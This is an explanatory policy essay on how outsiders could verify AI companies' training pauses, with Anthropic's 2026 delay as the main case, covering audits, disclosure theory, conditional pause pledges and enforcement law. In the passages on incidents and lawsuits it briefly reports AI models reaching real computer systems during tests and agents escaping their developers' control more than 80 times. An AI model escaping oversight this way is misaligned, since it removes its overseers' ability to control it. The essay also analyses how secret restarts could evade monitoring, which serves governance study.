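### What nobody outside can see

To check Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, an outsider would need to know when the run was originally due to start, when it starts, what staff do with existing models in the meantime, and how much of that work is safety research. Only Anthropic knows these things. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins.

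Outsiders can't measure the delay without knowing the original start date. Anthropic says it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but a move between those months could be as long as 13 weeks. A company that had never expected to be ready before January, perhaps because its chips were late, could announce the same delay without changing its plans. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a company that reveals its schedule only after changing it can't easily prove that the change was real.

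The start of a pretraining run is just as hard to see, because the run produces nothing for customers until months later. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. When releases overlap, a gap in pretraining may never show up as a gap in new products.

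Even a visible gap in a developer's releases can be hard to interpret. In November 2024, Anthropic removed a planned model, Claude 3.5 Opus, from its website. According to a Bloomberg report that the programmer Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision, and Amodei said the company still planned to release the model but would not commit to a timetable. Anthropic never released a model under that name. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had stopped training the model, been disappointed by the result or used the work in another model.

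Outsiders would also struggle to verify Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research, because safety research is exempt and the company decides what counts as safety. The Indian Express reports that safety work received 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July, which could serve as a rough benchmark. If a log of the 14 days showed that jobs using the new model took up 40 per cent of the research and development computing power, all labelled as safety work, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the labels, even though Anthropic has since moved many more staff to safety. But Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone keeping or publishing such a log.

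### One delay, two audiences

The public first heard of the delay through Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October. It includes the prospectus, in which a company that wants to sell shares describes its business and warns investors of the risks.

Anthropic listed among the risks its recent decision to put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", as quoted by Tech Trenches. It did this to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors had reason to care because more than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization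 risks*.

Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay in his essay as a safety measure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei gave improving the model's alignment as a second purpose and said the company had raised the standards it must meet before training. Amodei also called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The two accounts are compatible, because a delay can both make a model safer and cost the company money.

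Both accounts probably describe the same delay. If they do, nothing had stopped when Anthropic filed the prospectus, because the run was not due to start until November. News reports obscured this. NDTV reported in its headline that Anthropic "halts" training, and in the article that the company had "paused training" for more than a month. If the prospectus instead described an earlier delay, Anthropic has postponed the run twice and the total delay is longer than the essay suggests. Outsiders could tell whether there were one or two delays if they had two start dates.

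Tech Trenches is hostile to Anthropic but still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety when it addressed investors. If so, it had little reason to invent a delay. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of, since a warning can protect them if investors later sue.

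The legal risk applies only to what Anthropic wrote. A court could test the claim of "more than a month" against internal records, but the passage gives no start date that an outsider could see the company miss. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, may ask a company to substantiate its claims when they review its prospectus. They do not certify the answers, and the cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC usually publishes its staff's questions some weeks after a listing, so outsiders may yet learn whether anyone asked about the delay.

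Shareholders can't easily force the company to disclose more either. According to the cover, one special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The share price doesn't help outsiders judge the delay. It rose by about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

### What to conclude when a company says nothing

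If a company could easily prove that it had stopped but doesn't, outsiders might reasonably assume that it hasn't stopped. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when this kind of assumption is sound. Both studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can stay silent about it but can't lie. They found that sceptical buyers can get nearly all of these sellers to reveal the truth.

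Suppose eight AI companies each announce a six-week pause. Two never stop, two stop for two weeks, two for four weeks, and two for the full six. Each company can publish computer records that prove how long it stopped, and each wants the public to think its pause was as long as possible.

If no company publishes, the public assumes that each one stopped for the average time, which is three weeks. The companies that stopped for four or six weeks therefore publish to show that they stopped for longer. The average among the remaining four is then only one week, so the two-week companies have a reason to publish too. Only the companies that never stopped are still silent, and the public can infer from their silence that they didn't stop.

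Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that this reasoning fails if the audience doesn't know whether the silent party has anything to disclose. Suppose one company in each pair has no usable records to publish, and the public can't tell which. Of the four companies with records, those that stopped for four and six weeks publish, and the other two stay silent. The six silent companies stopped for 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 and 2 weeks, so the public credits each with the average, about 2.3 weeks. The company with records of a two-week pause has no reason to publish them, because it would get slightly less credit if it did. The companies that never stopped get the same credit as the one that stopped for six weeks but can't prove it.

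AI developers look more like Dye's companies than Grossman's and Milgrom's. A developer may not know everything that happened on its own computers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and was still finding things to tell other organisations about months later. Companies can also have legitimate reasons for silence. Anthropic declined to answer questions about its prospectus because "quiet period" rules limit what a company may say while it is selling shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A developer may also withhold details of a secure computing system because publishing them could help thieves.

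The companies in the example also agree that a longer pause is better news. A real developer may want regulators to expect a long pause and investors to expect a short one, so outsiders can't be sure which facts it would want to hide.

Dye's result suggests a remedy. If a law or contract required every developer to record when large training jobs start and which models those jobs use, everyone would know that the records existed. A developer that refused to show them would then look as bad as the silent companies in the first version of the example. Without such a rule, a developer that wants to keep its options open has a reason not to keep good records.

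### Ways of checking

| Means | What it could show about a pause | What it would miss | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and data-centre audits | Whether enough computing power is unaccounted for to train a large model | Small training jobs, better methods, undeclared chips | Researchers estimate capacity from outside; audits of what chips are doing are a proposal |
| Power measurements | Whether a large site is busy | What it is busy with | Operators and utilities have the data, but no public scheme uses it to check pauses |
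| Incident reports | Accidents that ought to lead to a pause | A restart that goes smoothly | California requires reports of the most serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | A secret restart or a false date | Anything that only a few loyal people know | Some legal protection exists |
| Embedded evaluators | Start dates, internal use, the reasons for resuming | Whatever the company withholds from them or won't let them publish | Working at Anthropic; a legal requirement is a proposal |

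#### Chips and electricity

Counting a developer's chips shows how much it could train, but the count stays the same during a pause, so an auditor would also need to know what the chips were doing. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips and promises a six-week halt to pretraining. Over those 42 days, its chips provide 21 million chip-days of computing. A forbidden training run would need 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. If the auditor can match 90 per cent of the computing to permitted work, the remaining 2.1 million chip-days are enough for nearly a quarter of the run. To rule out even a twentieth of the run, the auditor would have to account for about 98 per cent of the computing, which is hard when chips break down, wait for data or stand idle between jobs.

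The auditor would also have to find all the chips. Anthropic rents its computing from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and smaller suppliers, and each supplier sees only its own part. The auditor could not tell from the bills how much Anthropic is training, because the company must pay for much of this computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the draft prospectus that Mowshowitz quotes.

Anthropic, itself an AI developer, warned in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Silos are large, fixed and have only one use, whereas the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

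Even a perfect audit of pretraining would miss the growing share of progress that comes from later stages. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments have largely built their AI rules on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. The European Union, for example, requires developers to notify its Commission when the computing used to train a model passes a threshold. This is one of the few existing rules that require developers to inform a government about a large training run, but a developer that improves a model it has already declared may not have to notify the Commission again.

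Electricity use is also an unreliable sign that a developer has paused. Researchers can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, building permits and cooling equipment, and a utility can measure how much power it draws. If a site shut down, that would be strong evidence of a stop. But none of the pauses of 2026 required a shutdown, and a company that postpones pretraining will probably use the chips for RL training or for its customers. Large pretraining runs make thousands of chips start and stop work together, which can cause distinctive swings in power. A meter on site might detect these swings, unless the operator smooths them out with batteries, which operators have good reason to do anyway.

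#### Accidents and informants

Outsiders can use incident reports to judge when a developer ought to stop, and so to judge a company that carries on. In its prospectus, Anthropic described four models that reached real computer systems during tests before its summer pause, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV called these failures previously undisclosed. At least some of the details therefore became public because Anthropic was selling shares. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares.

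California's AI safety law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe, but not a company restarting training sooner than it promised. The reports are confidential, and the public will see only anonymised summaries.

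Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but a draft federal bill it promoted in Washington in October 2026 would have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation, according to Tech Trenches. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part.

A whistleblower could reveal facts that meters can't detect, such as a start date that managers have misstated. The chance that somebody speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. If 100 people know about a secret restart and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only ten people know, it is 18 per cent. The true chances are probably lower, because employees have the same managers and often own stock in the same company, so they don't decide independently.

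Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. These restrictions should make theft harder, which was one purpose of the delay, but they may also leave fewer employees able to notice if a run starts early.

The law also protects some informants better than others. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, which might exclude an engineer on the pretraining team. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, an employee who believes it misled investors about the delay can report this to the SEC and may earn a reward. An employee who knows only that the company broke a voluntary promise, without misleading investors or breaking a law, has much less protection.

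#### Assessors inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They could look up when a training job started, which model it used and whether staff had met the conditions for resuming. Outsiders could answer more of the questions about Anthropic's delay this way than by any other method in the table.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. He added that the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies recommends similar steps across the industry. The law he proposes would require evaluators at every frontier developer. Mathur reports that it would also make companies assess the risks before training a frontier model and let regulators block training they judge too dangerous. If companies had to submit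 those assessments in advance, a government would know that a training run was coming, which no outsider knows now.

METR, one of the groups that reviewed OpenAI, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings a week later. According to Tech Trenches, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. An inside assessor would find a start date much easier to establish than a rate of progress.

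Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A company can have good commercial and security reasons to redact evidence, but readers then have to take the assessor's word for the conclusion. If the assessor also needs the company's consent to publish, the company could stop the public from learning that a run had started early. METR's stay also ended before the month when the postponed run had been due to begin, so METR couldn't have seen whether the run was actually delayed.

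Another limit is that independent reviewers can expose a problem without confirming that it has been fixed. On 22 October, after a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, The Straits Times reports, but the groups had not verified the fixes, so the public has only the company's word for them.

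Reviewers judging whether a company is ready to resume would have to return and test its repairs before training restarted, because readiness depends on what the company does after the first review. Checking Anthropic's delay would take less work. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records in January could confirm the day pretraining begins, if Anthropic lets the evaluator publish it.

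## Can a promise to stop hold when rivals may continue?

Even a developer that let assessors watch every training run would be tempted to restart if its competitors had never stopped. Several AI companies have therefore offered the weaker assurance that they would slow down or pause if the others did.

### "We will stop if the others do"

Anthropic gave the clearest version on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a post about how much of the company's research its models now do. If systems existed that let developers check whether rivals around the world had really stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Other developers at or near the frontier would also have to verifiably do the same.

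This is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and it depends on checks nobody has built. Anthropic didn't name the rivals that would have to stop or say who would judge whether they had. Some readers missed the conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the post similarly. According to Scientific American, however, Anthropic had argued only for creating "the option to slow or temporarily pause".

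On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signers wanted the ability to slow down later, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

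In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, embedded evaluators, regardless of what others did. The second requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so they were not endorsing a stop. The only specific commitment from a rival reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) is Altman's promise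 that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

### A promise that may never fall due

Suppose two companies each promise to stop if the other stops. They keep their promises whether both stop or neither does, because a company can break its promise only by continuing after the other has stopped.

If a company promises to stop only if its rivals do, the condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. With five rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of joining, all five would join only about a third of the time. Real companies would influence one another, so one company stopping might lead the rest to stop, but one refusal could also release them all from their promises.

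The condition looked hard to meet in September. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had given China some reason to think so by writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. A lead would give American companies room to slow down, but a government asked to help preserve its rival's lead has little reason to join. Amodei thought a global agreement to pause was unlikely. The United States and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November, but it wouldn't limit anyone's AI training.

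The promise may also suit the company that makes it if that company is ahead, because a pause by everyone at once would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Anthropic's reply is that a developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. It made the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. If that is right, a sincere company would promise to stop only if its rivals did too, but so would a company that never expected to stop, and we can't tell from the wording which kind wrote it. What the company does to make a joint stop possible is better evidence. In June, Anthropic promised to help build the systems for checking a slowdown, and it has since let evaluators in. Both count in its favour, though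 they are much smaller sacrifices than a pause.

The reply also assumes that the speed of rivals is outside Anthropic's control. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Some critics want Anthropic to stop alone for a few months, hoping this would alarm governments and embarrass its rivals into following. Nobody has tried this, so it is unclear whether the rivals would also stop or would keep going and catch up.

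### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a laboratory could achieve by holding back alone. He uses the same 18-month scenario as in his paper on risk ceilings, but with three competing laboratories. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and a laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

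| What the laboratories do | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | About 20 months for the two | 57% |
| All follow a common rule that allows a year's delay at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

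If one laboratory holds back alone, risk falls by 27 per cent of the amount it would fall if the same restraint bound everyone. Its two rivals slow a little but still finish about four years before it does.

Gan explains the race by working out how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory accepts it. For the three acting together, the figure is 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate r, the cost of receiving profits a month later. For a laboratory that is racing, it is

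Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.0825, or 33 times as much. Nr is larger than r because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds. But most of the total comes from the contest for the prize.

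A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail because, at the slow pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.0025, and each laboratory would gain by speeding up. Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall to 54 per cent, and the laboratories would put all their remaining computing power into capability research.

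These results partly support both sides of the argument about stopping alone. If one laboratory stops, the risk falls considerably and its rivals don't speed up in response, although Gan finds that they might if the prize were smaller and the restraint slight. Most of the benefit still requires everyone to stop. The model can't test the claim that a lone stop favours careless developers, because all three laboratories in it take equal care. If the rivals were more careless than the laboratory that stopped, its stopping would remove a smaller share of the danger.

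Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. The 75 per cent risk at full speed is again the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. If that risk is 25 per cent instead, the joint rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

### How long both sides can stay stopped

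Even if the condition is met and everyone stops, each side can still resume in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long the agreement can survive that risk. It considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, that agree to halt capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research.

In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second 0.6. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies behind the July letter in the same way.

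According to Gan, monitoring can keep both countries to the agreement if it is strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough to be worth paying for.

1. The response window, w, is the time between the start of a secret advance and the point at which it is too late to answer. For an advance by the follower, that is the time it needs to catch up with the halted leader.
2. The monitoring intensity, m, is the average rate at which inspectors would discover a secret advance, in findings per month. The chance that they discover it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw).
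3. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. One who isn't caught gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) is no more than 2.5 − 1.0, which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This number measures the temptation to break out, so the condition is m ≥ temptation/w.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

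Both limits can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.89 months.

At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the length of its lag. About four fifths of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. The agreement therefore begins with time to spare. But Gan assumes that each country's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer the follower waits, the more computing power it has for a secret advance and the faster it would catch up.

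| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying, if the gain is 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, neither country gains enough from the agreement to justify monitoring strong enough to deter cheating.

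Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement alive until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled end of the pause would come before a secret advance could succeed, and this analysis no longer applies. If the cost doubles, the window would have to be at least 13.8 months, but it starts at 12, so the countries would never agree. If the leader needs two months to respond by restarting its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because pausing then removes more of the danger and is worth more to each of them.

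Two governments could thus sign such an agreement sincerely, keep to it for a year and a half, and then find that continuing no longer benefits either of them, even though the leader is exactly as far ahead as when they signed. In Fearon's model of territorial demands, each concession shifts power to the side that receives it, whereas in Gan's model the accumulation of chips is enough to undo the agreement without any concessions.

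A promise to stop for good is therefore hard to believe while both sides keep adding chips. Gan suggests an earlier restart date, extra safeguards, or a standard of detection that becomes stricter over time. Giving inspectors a year to discover cheating is enough at the start. But by month 12, a secret advance would take only 8.6 months to succeed, so inspectors who discovered it in its tenth month would meet their standard but be too late. Under his equations, the time a secret advance needs would stop shrinking if neither country added computing power, though he doesn't examine an agreement with such a limit.

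### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The claim that the window shrinks is more robust, because it assumes only that the frontier stays frozen while computing power grows.

In this model, a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time under the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average. Reducing this to 10 per cent would require six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

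Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken during the pause is decisive. The second assumption matters a great deal, because the follower would gain little by cheating if only finishing first counted. In his own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out all 36 months, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first because its own research is much faster.

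The agreement also depends on a believable threat to restart. In the main example, a race has a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. When Gan raises this to the 80 per cent used in his wider scenario, the leader would rather let the follower win than race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it at first. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a risk of only 25 per cent, pausing is worth less and the agreement lasts until just month 0.1.

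Even when all the conditions hold, both countries may still race, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Similarly, two companies that each promise to stop if the other stops may both carry on.

### When the rivals are equals

The 12 months in the main example come from the leader's advantage. A follower with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could never agree at the original cost, but they could at least begin at half that cost.

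If the countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. No amount of monitoring can deter that if any lead is decisive. Gan therefore supposes that a lead becomes decisive only when it is as large as the progress made in the first 12 months of full-speed development. After d months of pause, a secret programme would need

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

months to gain such a lead. That is 12 months at the start, 7 after a year and just under 4 after two years. The agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months of progress is enough to be decisive, the agreement can't start.

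Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this case than to a leader with a clear follower, since the top American companies are often only a few months apart. Gan's model is about countries, though. Companies may be easier to monitor, because an evaluator working inside a company can see more than a foreign inspector, and a government could hold them to an agreement. But if two companies relied on a private promise to stop together, each would have little time to discover that the other had restarted.

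### Who stopped and who carried on in 2026

The signers of the July letter cited "intense competitive pressure" as a reason why no laboratory can slow down alone, Axios reports. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Each stopped because of its own incidents and resumed when it judged its own safeguards ready. This counts against the claim that a laboratory can never slow down alone. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, so a company could make one without losing a lead of several months, and they are weak evidence about what a company would do if safety required a year-long pause.

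OpenAI's August pause was also a small test of Anthropic's June promise. Anthropic said it had no need to follow its closest rival's example, and it released an updated model on 1 September. This did not break the promise, because only one rival was known to have stopped, for two weeks and only in part, and no outsider had verified it. Anthropic could have given the same answer to every pause any developer announced in 2026.

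The positions were reversed in November, when Anthropic postponed its pretraining run and OpenAI seems to have kept training. Altman had agreed in September to match Anthropic's evaluators, but that agreement didn't oblige him to match its delays.

New products are a poor guide to whether a rival took advantage of a pause. A model released while a competitor has stopped has usually finished most of its training beforehand, and its developer might have released it that week anyway. Moving staff or chips to exploit the pause would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see that. A promise among American companies also wouldn't cover their foreign competitors. Axios notes that Chinese models whose files anyone can download are catching up with American ones, and their developers could continue even if every American laboratory stopped.

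## What would make a promise to stop harder to break?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restarted work when they judged themselves ready, and if they had judged too soon, they would have faced little more than criticism. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for commitment devices the United States could use to convince rival states that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could arrange to lose something if it broke its word, which they call tying hands, or take a step that leaves it hardly able to break its word, which they call a foreclosure guarantee.

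Patell and Guest have less confidence in penalties for breaking a promise when AI could change the stakes. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and the officials who accepted it may have left or changed their minds. AI developers have both problems on a smaller scale. France reduced these problems by dismantling its nuclear test site, but a developer has nothing so hard to rebuild. It could rent out the chips meant for a training run until the promised date, but that would stop the run only if the developer couldn't find other chips.

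### Laws that hold a company to its own rules

California's SB 53 comes closest to turning a developer's promise into law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses what goes into its framework, so if it included a training pause, restarting early would break the law. A pause announced only in a blog post would not have the same protection. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

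The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On a plain reading, it could drop the pause and restart before publishing the change. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point, because the company had to publish a change before acting on it. Such rewriting is common. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra neared a critical threshold.

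The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models against behaviour like deception and sabotage, and the Midas Project said the company had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test. When a company interprets its own unclear rule, it can read the rule in a way that releases it from the commitment, even if it didn't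 plan the ambiguity.

The September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a framework to meet SB 53 that committed it to rating every new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project found no such ratings for three later releases, including Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI assigned the ratings without publishing them.

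No court or regulator is known to have ruled on either complaint yet, and the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Even if all three missing sets of ratings were violations and each drew the maximum fine of $1 million, OpenAI would owe $3 million. If delaying a model cost a developer $10 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation would equal less than two and a half hours of delay. A fine that small can't outweigh a commercial reason to restart, though it can embarrass a company.

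New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Business Standard notes that neither state's law limits how quickly models can improve themselves.

The European Union's AI Act has heavier penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the delay in the example. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act's own duties, such as testing for and reducing serious risks, which do not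 generally include keeping a promise to pause. The powers also depend largely on the model reaching the European market. A developer that broke a pause and used the new model only in its American offices could argue that the Act did not apply.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer-protection law covers a company's public statements, whether or not they appear in a safety framework. In August, a group of state attorneys general warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken such laws. California sued on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

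This suit matters for promises about training because it challenges what OpenAI did in its own research environment, before any release. The total fine would depend on how a court counted violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two companies named, the fines would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it instead counted everyone who received a misleading assurance.

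A court order could affect OpenAI more than the fines would. California wants a judge to make the company monitor its agents, secure its test environments and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A company that disobeys such an order risks being held in contempt of court, and it can't change the order by itself. OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

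Other plaintiffs want courts to go further. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users and wants Altman held personally liable. Personal liability would change the decision-maker's incentives, whereas a fine on the company ultimately falls on shareholders. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii says he wants a local pause on OpenAI's products until the company restores its earlier commitment to devote 20 per cent of resources to safety research, among other measures. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits have asked a court to halt further AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

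Deception law works best against a company that lied. If a company meant to pause for a year and changed its mind after six months, a court may find that it deceived nobody when it made the promise. The company would face a greater legal risk if it kept advertising the pause after deciding to end it.

Securities law has a similar gap. The SEC can sue a listed company such as Anthropic for misleading investors about a pause, and so can investors who lost money. But if Anthropic broke its word by starting its delayed run before January, and its shares rose on the news, most shareholders would gain, and only those who had sold because they believed in the delay would have much to complain about. American law also shields many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts come with adequate warnings. Securities law can therefore discourage a company from inventing a pause, but it does little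 for members of the public who wanted the pause to last.

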